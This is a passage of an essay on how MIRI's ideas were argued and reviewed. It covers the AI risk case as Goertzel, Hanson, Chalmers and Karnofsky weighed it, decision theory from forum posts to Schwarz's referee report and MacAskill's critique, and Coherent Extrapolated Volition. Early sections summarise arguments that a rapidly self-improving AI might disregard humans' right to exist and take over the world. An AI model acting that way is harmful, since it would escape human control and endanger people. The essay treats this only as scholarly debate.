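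In the full essay, which IEET, a technology think tank, also carried, Goertzel said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument for this claim anywhere. He asked readers to send him a link if one existed. Meanwhile he put one together himself from conversations and online material:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans.
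- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for them.
- An AI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless its designers have proved it Friendly, an AI that improves this fast will probably not respect our right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if you accepted the premises, and he found the first premise reasonably plausible. He thought human values were robust because they had survived a great deal of change over history. He accepted that very fast self-improvement was possible but expected progress towards it to be gradual, and he had no strong opinion about what would happen afterwards. He added that arguing that a disaster is possible is very different from arguing that it is likely.

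He wanted researchers to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, study how they behaved, and develop a theory from the results. His critics thought even this was too dangerous. Their view is consistent but very hard to test, because anyone who holds it has a reason to forbid the experiments that might refute it.

Goertzel could have put numbers on some of his uncertainty. The physicist Michael Nielsen did this in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, which he posted on a personal website without needing a journal. He split the argument into three steps: humans build human-level AI, it rapidly improves itself, and the result transforms the world. He thought a reasonable person could give each of the first two steps a probability between 10% and 90%, and the last between 20% and 90%, each time assuming the step before it had happened.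 Multiplying the ranges gives anything from 0.2% to about 73%. That range is too wide to settle much, but splitting the argument lets readers who disagree see which step they disagree about.

The Institute eventually engaged with Goertzel directly. In January 2012, Muehlhauser opened *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) by listing what he and Goertzel agreed on.

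The argument should have appeared in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, since Hanson, a professional economist, kept asking for it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) takes 55 short chapters to get from the opening posts to the conclusion. It includes a post by Hanson near the end called "What Core Argument?" and a summary by Kaj Sotala of more than fifty pages.

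Hanson began by imagining a company that secretly improves a set of tools, uses them to improve the tools further, and finally takes over the world. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had planned to use better tools to build better tools, and he understood what computers could do long before most people, but his team lost most of its funding a few years after the demonstration. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought human brains were a better comparison, because our ancestors had taken over the world.

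One case can't settle what a superhuman AI would do, but Hanson was at least comparing the claim with a real event. The blog also helped clear up misunderstandings. When Hanson used "unfriendly" to describe an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the rest, Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word for an AI's ultimate goals and its behaviour. Hanson apologised and rewrote the sentence.

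Yudkowsky's overall argument was much harder to work out. Chris Hallquist, who tried to write about the debate, reported that Yudkowsky's points were "not clearly articulated at all" and that he ended up with very little even after filling the gaps with his best guesses. Muehlhauser quoted this in his reply to Karnofsky and said he had felt the same way.

### A philosopher writes out the premises

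David Chalmers took up the same subject after the Institute invited him to speak at its 2009 Singularity Summit. In *The Singularity* (2010), published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, he observed that most earlier discussion had taken place outside universities. He thanked Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar of the Institute for their comments.

Chalmers wanted opponents to see exactly what they had to deny. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument was:

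1. People will build AI before long, unless a "defeater" stops them.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again with that exception.
4. So AI++ will arrive in the next few centuries or so, unless a defeater prevents it.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A critic who had heard him present it complained that the exception for defeaters reduced it to saying that something will happen unless something stops it. In the paper, Chalmers counts as defeaters only things that prevent intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to try. If superintelligence is impossible, his conclusion is false even with the exception for defeaters.

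For the first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to copy on a computer, and that evolution has already produced intelligence once. For the second, he argued that people can usually improve their methods of building things. The third depends on what he called the proportionality thesis: if one designer is more intelligent than another by some amount, the systems it can design will be more intelligent by the same amount. An AI 10 points smarter than its human designers could then build one 10 points smarter than itself, and so on without limit.

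If the thesis is false, the process may level off. If the first generation gains 10 points and each later one gains 90% as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed 100 points. If each gains half as much as the one before, the limit is 20 points.

Twenty-six commentaries followed, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). The commentary was open, signed and written after publication, unlike ordinary refereeing, but it brought nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers to the subject. By his rough count, fifteen contributors were sympathetic and ten were sceptical. Only six of the sceptics engaged with his premises, and only three did so in detail.

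Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that the improvements might shrink and approach a limit, as in the example above. Chalmers replied that his definitions required every improvement to be at least a certain size. That answers the objection as McDermott put it but leaves open whether real systems could keep making improvements of that size. Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never produce a machine of a more powerful mathematical type. Chalmers answered that mice and Einstein might both be of the ordinary type, which would leave plenty of room for machines of that type to surpass Einstein. Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce AI++. Chalmers pointed out that at three IQ points a decade, three centuries would add only 90 points.

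One objection did change Chalmers's argument from evolution. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved even if that almost never happens, because the other planets have nobody to notice. Our existence is therefore weak evidence that evolving intelligence is easy. Chalmers gave the argument a secondary role, partly for this reason and partly because another commentator had stressed how complex evolution is. Shulman and Bostrom already worked on AI risk, so the correction came largely from inside the field.

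Chalmers reported a "mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the whole argument might depend on it. The best challenge to it may have come from a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley, who asked whether a superb teacher could train even better teachers and set off a "teaching explosion". This doesn't happen, and anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion has to explain why designing AI is different. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote about 150 pages on much the same question, how much a mind gains by investing in its own improvement, and the Institute published them as a technical report.

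Because Chalmers had stated his argument precisely, critics in the symposium could say which premise they rejected, and he could say which of them had missed his argument. But he was already one of the world's best-known philosophers, and the journal had solicited the commentaries. An unknown author from the Institute who submitted the same premises would probably have attracted far fewer. Chalmers also concluded only that superintelligence would come. Most commentators said little about whether it would be dangerous, which was the part of the case Goertzel had been unable to find.

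The commentators could not test the predicted dates either. I. J. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021 in a 1996 article that he later marked as obsolete. Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over half.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, and had become an advocate of work on AI risk. He summarised his reasons in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and gave the full history in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

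In 2012 he had assumed that an important subject would have experts. Since the experts had not endorsed the Institute, he guessed that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to reply. He thought the distinction between tools and agents was probably one of those counterarguments.

He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He learned that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the Institute's concerns or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed them. They didn't necessarily have reasons for dismissing the risk. If only two in a hundred specialists have examined an argument, the silence of the other 98 is almost no evidence about whether it is sound.

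The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* surprised Karnofsky more than anything else. When he skimmed the book before publication, he thought its message was very similar to the Institute's, though clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, it got a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and none of the AI researchers he read used his argument about tools. Reports from a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

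This comes close to a comparison between two presentations of the same argument. The clearer one did much better, which supports Karnofsky's original complaint about vagueness, though Bostrom's position as an Oxford professor and AI's progress by 2014 may also explain the difference. The main things that changed Karnofsky's mind were a book, a conference and many conversations, none of them a journal article.

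He concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and some of the Institute's staff. An editor in 2005 would therefore have had trouble finding a referee who could judge the whole case. A philosopher could still have checked the reasoning about goals, and a computer scientist could have checked the assumptions about software. Together they would probably have asked for the premises that Goertzel was still looking for in 2010.

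Karnofsky also became less confident about tools. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and he thought it might make agents easier to build than tools. It was also very hard to see why modern machine learning systems did what they did. AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so Muehlhauser's 2012 warning that economic incentives would push developers beyond tools has held up better than Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the default.

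His views on feedback also softened. Open Philanthropy had looked at 100 claimed philanthropic successes, and many seemed to have come from planning and reasoning with little chance to adjust. He was also struck by how often Jeremy Bentham and other Enlightenment thinkers had reached conclusions that now look right. When he checked how badly famous scientists had gone wrong outside their own fields, he found fewer blunders than he expected.

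This evidence is weaker than the rest because Karnofsky was mostly looking at people who are famous for having been right. He was aware of the problem but thought it could not explain everything he had found. He still believed that people who wanted to do good paid too little attention to feedback, and he said he would not necessarily call readers unreasonable for keeping his own 2012 view.

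## What happened when the decision theory met referees?

Referees saw little of the Institute's case on AI risk before 2012, so its work on decision theory is better evidence of how referees received its research. Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose, and Yudkowsky proposed a new theory of this kind on LessWrong in 2009. Over the next eleven years, work on that theory and its successor progressed from forum comments to a long manuscript and a preprint, then a rejection, and finally publication in a leading philosophy journal.

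### Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky started from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face two boxes. Box A is open and contains $1,000. Box B is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right about such choices 99% of the time has already guessed what you will do and left. She put the million in box B only if she predicted that you would take only that box.

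| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If you take only box B, there is a 99% chance that it is full, so you get 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. If you take both boxes, the predictor has probably foreseen it and left box B empty, so you get 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 on average. Taking only box B has the higher average payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

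Causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes. You judge an act by what it would cause, and nothing you do now can change what is in box B. Whether that box is full or empty, you will be $1,000 richer if you take box A as well. The main rival, evidential decision theory, recommends whichever act you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. In Newcomb's problem, that means taking only box B.

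The evidential theory seems to go wrong elsewhere. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagined a gene that makes people more likely to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death in both groups, but most people who chew it have the gene, so learning that you had decided to chew would be bad news. An evidential decision theorist therefore appears to refuse the gum. Yudkowsky wanted a single rule under which an agent would take only box B and chew the gum.

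### How timeless decision theory reaches one box

His solution was to have the agent treat its decision as the output of a computation that other things may also depend on. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) later explained this in *Functional Decision Theory* using two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who sees one answer can be fairly sure of the other, because both depend on the same fact of arithmetic.

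In Newcomb's problem, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Draw a diagram of what influences what. Your choice and the contents of box B together determine how much money you get, and the prediction determines the contents of box B.
2. Add a point to the diagram for the output of the reasoning you are now going through. You don't know this output yet.
3. Draw an arrow from that point to your choice, and another to the prediction, because the predictor worked out what your reasoning would conclude.
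4. Suppose the output is "take one box". The prediction changes along with your choice, so box B is 99% likely to be full, and you expect $990,000.
5. Suppose instead that the output is "take both". Box B is now only 1% likely to be full, and you expect $11,000.
6. Return the output with the higher figure, which is "take one box".

Under the same procedure, you chew the gum. Your reasoning didn't affect which genes you inherited, so there is no arrow from its output to the gene. Your chance of having the gene is the same whether you suppose that you chew or that you don't, and chewing lowers your risk.

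Yudkowsky admitted at the end of 2009 that he could not make all of this exact. His equation for picking the best output contained a black box that he had not finished formalising. He also didn't know how to state the rules for drawing arrows from an unknown mathematical fact. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had worked out such rules for physical causes, but Yudkowsky could extend them only intuitively.

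This is a serious gap, because a computation has only one possible output for a given input. If your reasoning in fact concludes "take one box", then supposing that it concludes "take both" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 equals 7,000. We need to know what else changes under that supposition, and ordinary logic doesn't help, because anything follows from a contradiction.

### The thesis offer and the demand to ship

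In an early online discussion of Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky said the problem was solved except for some matters of mathematical representation. He had not explained it fully because that would have taken a series of posts. He also repeated a "standing offer" to write a PhD thesis on it if a university would let him skip years of classes. Other commenters suggested British research degrees, which have no coursework, though they doubted that a department would admit someone without an undergraduate degree. He replied that every university he knew of gave doctorates for earlier work only to its own former students.

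The offer shows he was willing to have experts examine the theory, since a thesis has examiners. Nobody in the discussion seems to have found a way around the entry requirements, but he didn't need a university's permission to submit a paper to a journal.

In the argument under Salamon's 2009 call for fellows, a commenter told Yudkowsky that real artists ship and that he hadn't. The commenter called his decision theory vaporware and said it would be lost if a bus hit him the next day. Yudkowsky answered that he had explained enough for Wei Dai and some others to understand it. He thought any competent philosopher who read the books he had listed could reconstruct the theory from his August 2009 post on its ingredients.

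Dai disagreed, although he was Yudkowsky's own example of a reader who understood. He had an intuitive grasp of the theory and had got research ideas from it, but he could not look for flaws in it. He proposed that a scientific description should be detailed enough for a reader to find a flaw if there is one. If the theory was wrong, someone trying to reconstruct it would get stuck and could not tell whether the mistake was theirs or Yudkowsky's. Most people would then give up, so Yudkowsky would never hear about the flaw.

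This is a better test than publication in a journal, and Yudkowsky's outline failed it. He more or less agreed, replying that the post would only take a reader as far as he had got himself.

### What the forum achieved

Informal discussion still produced a lot in a short time. On 13 August 2009, Dai published his own theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, explaining that there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon. Yudkowsky's post on the ingredients of his theory appeared within a week. According to Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory*, Gary Drescher, who had written a book on related questions, proposed a third theory in a comment the next day.

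Dai asked what an AI should do if it knows its own program and everything it has observed. He answered that it should consider every possible world in which that program runs on those observations, and choose the output that makes those worlds go best overall. The theory later became known as updateless decision theory because the agent doesn't first rule out the worlds that its observations contradict.

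One of Dai's examples was counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced on LessWrong that March. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, so paying now looks like a pure loss. Dai's agent still pays. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that always pays gains an average of $4,950 per toss, compared with nothing for one that never pays.

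Yudkowsky had posted problems he couldn't solve, and he credited Dai with solving one of them. Dai also found a bug in his own theory and published a correction in February 2010. The corrected version chooses a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation, instead of choosing each action separately. The correction lasted; the 2017 paper notes that its authors also prefer to formalise their theory this way.

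Other readers had less to work with. One complained under Dai's post that people kept referring to timeless decision theory as if it were something real, when all of it was unpublished work by Yudkowsky. Some of the discussion was also private. Drescher sent an important test case to a closed mailing list in April 2010, but it didn't appear publicly until May 2011. That thirteen-month delay, which no referee caused, was about as long as the average journal in Björk and Solomon's study took to publish a paper.

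### The 2010 manuscript and its first readers

Yudkowsky then wrote up the theory in a manuscript of more than a hundred pages. The section called "The Timeless Decision Procedure" begins on page 98, after he has covered earlier work on the puzzle, precommitment (binding yourself in advance), and Pearl's diagrams. He also argues that a causal or evidential decision-maker that could rewrite itself would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems.

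LessWrong readers responded to Yudkowsky's manuscript much as referees would. One read about 25 pages and then skipped ahead to find the theory. He found a long, confusing sentence about it, a statement that the formal presentation would come later, and a notice that the manuscript had been cut off. He asked Yudkowsky to come back with a version cut to a dozen pages. Another read it all and praised the writing and the explanation of causal diagrams, but found no formal advance on what the forum already knew. A third was disappointed by the lack of rigour but slightly relieved, because he was writing his own paper on decision theory. Another reader wondered whether Yudkowsky could get a PhD for the manuscript.

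The commenters had identified the right problems, but Yudkowsky did not have to fix them. In June 2011 a reader compared a new version with the old one and found about three pages of added references, no notice about the cut, and hardly any new text. A journal editor with the same comments would have refused to print the manuscript until Yudkowsky had shortened it and stated the theory. He might have withdrawn it instead, since he said he wrote slowly in a formal style.

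### The equation arrives

A formal statement came in October 2017, when Yudkowsky posted a paper on arXiv with Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director. They called the new version functional decision theory. It gives each of the three theories a formula for the quantity that an agent should make as large as possible. If *V* is the value of the outcome and *a* is a possible act, the formulas are, slightly simplified:

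- Evidential: E(*V* | *Act* = *a*), the average value given the news that you do *a*.
- Causal: E(*V* | do(*Act* = *a*)), the average value if something sets your act to *a* and only the effects of the act change.
- Functional: E(*V* | do(*FDT* = *a*)), the average value if your decision procedure has the output *a* and everything that depends on that output changes.

The functional formula requires a diagram of what depends on the output. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that could work out what the world would be like if any given mathematical statement were true, but they wrote that it is "not clear how to define" one. Instead, they assumed that the agent already has the right diagram. They called working out such diagrams from evidence perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Yudkowsky had described much the same gap to Dai eight years earlier.

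Still, the paper meets Dai's standard much better than the manuscript did. A reader can follow and check every step of Newcomb's problem, and even find a small error. The paper correctly gives the functional agent's average for taking one box as $990,000, but gives the evidential agent's as $999,000, although the probabilities are identical.

Yudkowsky and Soares also defend a stranger recommendation. Suppose both boxes are transparent and you can see the million in box B. The predictor put it there because she expected you to leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing the million. Causal and evidential decision theorists both take the extra $1,000. A functional decision theorist leaves it, because agents who would take it almost always find box B empty.

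### A referee explains his report

A philosophy journal that has not been publicly named rejected a version of the paper. One of its referees, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, published most of his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 post on his blog. He had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions. The editors decided against it because the paper had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems.

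Schwarz thought the theory's recommendations were insane, but he said this was not why he had criticised the paper, since published papers rarely convince him either. He expected a paper to make a significant point, write it clearly, place it correctly among earlier work and support it with coherent arguments. In his view, this one did only the first.

Schwarz's most useful complaint was that the paper kept switching between two questions. In some passages the agent asks what would happen if it took one box, and in others what would happen if functional decision theory recommended taking one box. The answers can differ. If you can see that box B is empty, then in the ordinary sense of the words, you would get nothing by taking it alone. But if the theory recommended taking one box, the predictor would probably have filled box B. Schwarz advised dropping the first question.

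He also questioned the impossible suppositions, and his worries went beyond the gap that the paper admits. Suppose the theory recommends one act in one problem and a different act in another. The paper had no rule for whether the second answer changes when an agent imagines the theory giving a different answer to the first problem. If it does change, the agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

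The paper also claimed that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce covers functional decision theory. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions will act as if maximising expected value. Schwarz pointed out that functional decision theory probably violates two of the conditions. Joyce assumes that your probabilities remain coherent after you suppose something, which is doubtful if you suppose a mathematical falsehood. He also assumes that when you evaluate an act, you suppose that it happens. But a functional decision theorist may evaluate refusing to pay a blackmailer by supposing that nobody blackmails her, in which case she never gets to refuse.

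Other complaints concerned fairness to rival views. Schwarz said that most defenders of causal and evidential decision theory deny that their theories fail in the cases the paper uses against them. He also said the paper had overlooked similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. The arXiv version lists a 1994 work by Gauthier among related ideas, so Schwarz may have read a different draft or wanted a discussion of Gauthier's earlier book.

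### Blackmail and the reluctant parent

In Schwarz's blackmail example, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and you will never be in such a situation again. A functional decision theorist refuses to pay, because blackmailers tend to avoid people they know won't pay. Schwarz replied that you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

One defender objected in the comments that this depends on how well the blackmailer predicts people, and the arithmetic supports him. If ruin costs $100,000 and people who pay always get blackmailed, refusing is better on average only if it reduces your chance of being blackmailed to less than one in 100,000. Schwarz accepted that the theory sometimes recommends paying, but answered that he only needed one possible blackmailer who predicts well enough to make it recommend refusing. He is right about that, though such a blackmailer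 has to be extraordinarily reliable.

His other example, Procreation, is harder for the defenders. You are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. You would rather be miserable than never have existed.

In an example with invented numbers, a good life is worth 100, a miserable life 10 and never existing 0. If functional decision theory recommends having the child, your father had you, and you get 10. If it recommends against, he probably didn't, and you would have only a 5% chance of existing, so the average is 5% of 100, or 5. A functional decision theorist therefore has the child and gets the miserable life. A causal decision theorist notices that he already exists, doesn't have the child, and gets 100.

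Defenders made several replies over the years. One was that the comparison is unfair because only the functional agent's existence is at stake, but we can give the causal agent the same father. A better reply, from October 2022, was that the father's choice could not have been the same as yours. Your existence depends on his decision but his own did not, so he had no similar reason to have a child. If he did have the same reason, because of his own father, then we have to ask about the grandfather, and so on.

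Schwarz answered that he had stipulated only that you have reason to believe your father faced the same choice. He was willing to be corrected, but he wanted to see the theory properly applied to the case. Nobody could really do that, because the theory has no exact rule for when two people's decisions count as outputs of the same computation. Dai had predicted roughly this in 2009. When a theory is incomplete, neither its critics nor its defenders can show whether a bad result comes from the theory or from a mistake in applying it.

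### MacAskill's bomb

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill made a similar case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), a LessWrong post that no journal had refereed. Carl Shulman had suggested that he write something quick to help explain why academic decision theorists and the rationality community disagreed. MacAskill apologised that the post was sloppier than a philosophy paper.

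In his main example, you have to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated your choice and put the bomb in the left box because, according to her note, she expected you to take the right one. If she had expected you to take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. Her predictions were wrong once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

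According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends the left box. If your decision procedure output "left", the simulation would have gone left too, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100. He thought that any acceptable theory must obey a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that when you know exactly what each act will get you, you should choose the act with the best result. An agent who takes the left box plainly violates this principle, because they burn to death to save $100.

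Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, defended going left in the comments. He thought we should judge a way of choosing by how it does on average, before anyone knows what the predictor did. Agents who always go right lose $100 every time, while those who always go left lose nothing, except for one in a trillion trillion who dies. Going left therefore does better on average unless your life is worth more than 100 trillion trillion dollars. Demski compared the unlucky agent to a gambler who made an excellent bet, lost, and then complained that the bet was irrational.

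The comparison is fair up to a point, but a gambler has usually placed the bet before the dice land, while the person facing the bomb can still choose the other box. Demski and MacAskill disagree about whether a rational act is the one with the best results from here or the one that the best overall plan would prescribe. MacAskill accepted that it can be rational to become the sort of person who keeps promises, even if some particular promise is not worth keeping. Schwarz had made the related suggestion that an agent with pride or concern for others will resist blackmail or cooperate without a new decision theory. Demski thought the best plan should always consist of the best acts.

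Another commenter conceded more. Suppose the simulated version of you also sees a bomb, so you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. If you care only about yourself, you might reason that your choice won't hurt you if you're the simulation but could kill you if you're the real person, so you should go right. Dai's theory can't represent that kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to what happens in the world without marking any one copy as "me". The commenter thought this could be a problem for applying the theory to humans, but not for designing an AI, which doesn't need selfish values.

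MacAskill also questioned how often the theory would recommend taking one box. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. She would be right more often than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning, so a functional decision theorist would presumably take both boxes and end up poorer. He also doubted that there is a fact about which computation a machine is performing. If a foreign calculator puts a minus sign where ours has none, it may be doing a different sum, or its makers may use the sign differently.

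Demski accepted several of these points. He sympathised with the complaint about weak predictors, called the missing account of impossible suppositions a grave difficulty, and agreed that the 2017 paper "dropped the ball" when it claimed its theory did best on "fair" problems without defining "fair". He thought other theories would eventually face the same difficulty with impossible suppositions, and that Dai's version already had a clear measure of success for many simple cases.

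The argument has mostly continued on forums. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replied to MacAskill on LessWrong in 2021, and people were still posting about the bomb thought experiment in July 2026. I don't know of a refereed paper from 2024 to 2026 that discusses these exchanges in detail.

### The paper that got through

A different paper on functional decision theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), did get into a journal. Soares wrote it with Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher. MIRI announced it in March 2017 (*New paper*, 2017), and Soares and Levinstein presented it at a workshop in Seattle that May.

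The title refers to an old story about a man who learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted whether the man will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and will be waiting there. A causal decision theorist who decides to flee to Aleppo concludes that Death must be there, so Damascus looks better, but once he decides to stay, Aleppo looks better again. A functional decision theorist expects Death to be wherever he decides to go, so he stays in Damascus and saves the cost of the journey.

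The forum checked this paper quickly too. *Statistical Death in Damascus*, a LessWrong analysis, compared the paper's theory with Joyce's version of causal decision theory. It contained a calculus error, and its writer marked the post as wrong, explained the mistake and linked to a corrected version. Journals are seldom as quick or as open about corrections.

Levinstein and Soares removed references to their own work from the manuscript they prepared for *The Journal of Philosophy*, presumably for anonymous review. The paper acknowledges that a full statement of the theory would require an account of logically impossible suppositions and of when two algorithms are similar. MIRI reported in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that the journal had accepted the paper, which appeared in the May 2020 issue (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

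The abstract changed slightly before publication. The 2017 version and the later anonymous manuscript said that causal and evidential decision theory "both face fatal counterexamples". The published version says only that they "face counterexamples". The journal has not published its referees' reports, so we can't tell who asked for the change, but Schwarz had objected to the same kind of overstatement in the other paper.

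The two papers had the same basic gap, so the gap alone can't explain why only one was accepted. Levinstein's training and the accepted paper's narrower argument probably helped, and perhaps luck did too, since the leading philosophy journals reject nearly all submissions. Schwarz thought the rejected paper could have been published after a few more rounds of major revisions. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who knew philosophy journals considered even that verdict an exceptional achievement for authors with no formal training in philosophy.

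### What the referees added and what it cost

Forum readers had found the deepest problem by 2009, and they told Yudkowsky that the formal theory was missing as soon as they saw the manuscript. Referees can't take credit for either discovery. The forum also made constructive contributions that no one would expect from a referee, including Dai's theory and his correction to it.

Schwarz's report was better on the points that required a specialist. He had read Joyce's theorem closely enough to name the conditions that fail, and he knew what defenders of the rival theories would say. He also noticed that the paper addressed two different questions. Readers who had already learned from the forum what the theory is supposed to mean, as many on LessWrong had but few referees had, could easily miss this.

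His account is also some evidence against Vance's fear that academia rejects ideas for being unconventional. Schwarz rejected the theory but still thought the paper made a point worth publishing. He denied that the editors had turned it down because its authors were outsiders. He is describing his own conduct and only one journal's decision, but the later acceptance of *Cheating Death in Damascus* supports his account.

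The successful paper was accepted about 32 months after it was announced and appeared in print six months later. Some of the time before acceptance may have passed before the paper was submitted, or at an earlier journal that rejected it. Readers lost little, because the paper was on MIRI's website throughout. An academic dissertation on one of the theory's test cases cites the unrefereed versions of both 2017 papers. Nobody has published how many hours went into revising either paper, and the hours spent revising the rejected one did not lead to a journal article.

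The earlier delay was much longer. Nearly eight years passed between Yudkowsky's outline of August 2009 and the announcement of the paper that a journal eventually accepted. Meanwhile, philosophers were publishing related ideas in refereed journals. In a later post, Schwarz cites Christopher Meacham's "Binding and Its Consequences" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2010) and a 2011 article in *Synthese* by Wolfgang Spohn, who argued that even causal decision theorists should take only one box.

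## Did the work become illegible to outsiders?

Schwarz rejected functional decision theory, but he understood what Yudkowsky and Soares were proposing, because by 2017 they were writing in the vocabulary of academic decision theory. Outsiders had more trouble with the Institute's earlier work. Yudkowsky had invented terms for ideas that already had names and spread his arguments over long chains of posts. Most of this work had also never passed peer review, which busy experts often use to decide what to read.

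### Thirty posts or one paper

Muehlhauser complained in his early 2011 post that people kept asking why nobody could just program an AI to maximise human happiness. The Institute had an answer, but a newcomer had to read dozens of interdependent posts and articles to find it. He wanted a short, well-cited paper on each such question, in language academics already knew.

Muehlhauser later told Vance that a paper had sometimes summed up what Yudkowsky had taken 30 posts to say. If each reader has a 95% chance of getting through each post in a series, only about 21% will finish all 30. Even at 99%, about a quarter will drop out. Real readers skip around, so this only illustrates how quickly small losses add up. Muehlhauser then withdrew his point about papers, because Yudkowsky could have written the summary as a blog post.

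Short papers have the opposite problem. Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote one for *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. Muehlhauser thought the magazine might reject it because it was too philosophical and left them no space to answer all the common objections. Yudkowsky's series was so long partly because he had tried to answer them.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition in translation

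Muehlhauser's main example was Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The paper responds to a real difficulty. Nobody can write down everything that people value, and a powerful AI that pursued an incomplete list could do terrible things. Yudkowsky's proposal has three steps for the AI to follow:

1. Predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.
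2. Keep the wishes on which these predictions converge and which don't conflict with one another.
3. Act on those wishes.

People's wishes also govern the method, because the AI has to extrapolate and interpret them in the way they would want.

Muehlhauser imagined that it was still 2004 and that he was helping Yudkowsky rewrite the paper for a journal. He would have begun by placing it among the roughly two dozen existing works on how to make an AI behave ethically, which went under several names. Then he would have looked for established equivalents of Yudkowsky's terms:

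| Yudkowsky's term | What academics already called it |
|---|---|
| Friendly AI, as a field of study | Machine ethics, artificial morality or computational ethics |
| Volition | Informed desire, or what someone would want if fully informed |
| Extrapolation, when it corrects a mistaken belief | Distinguishing means from ends |
| Extrapolation, when it alters what someone ultimately wants | A change in ends |
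| Spread | Uncertainty |
| Muddle | Inconsistency or incoherence |

His most serious complaint was about the two senses of "extrapolation". Suppose a man wants to punish his neighbour because he thinks the neighbour poisoned his dog. If he learns that someone else did it, he will leave the neighbour alone but still want revenge. He has changed his mind about the means and kept the same end. If he had grown up in a gentler community, he might not want revenge at all, and then his ends would be different.

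The distinction matters because the two changes need different defences. Few people would object if an AI corrected a factual mistake on their behalf, but it is much less obvious that an AI should follow the wishes they would have had after a different upbringing. One commenter doubted that the distinction mattered much for a proposal that would change people's wishes so greatly. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful, but had left it out because the paper did not discuss the problems of building such a system in much detail.

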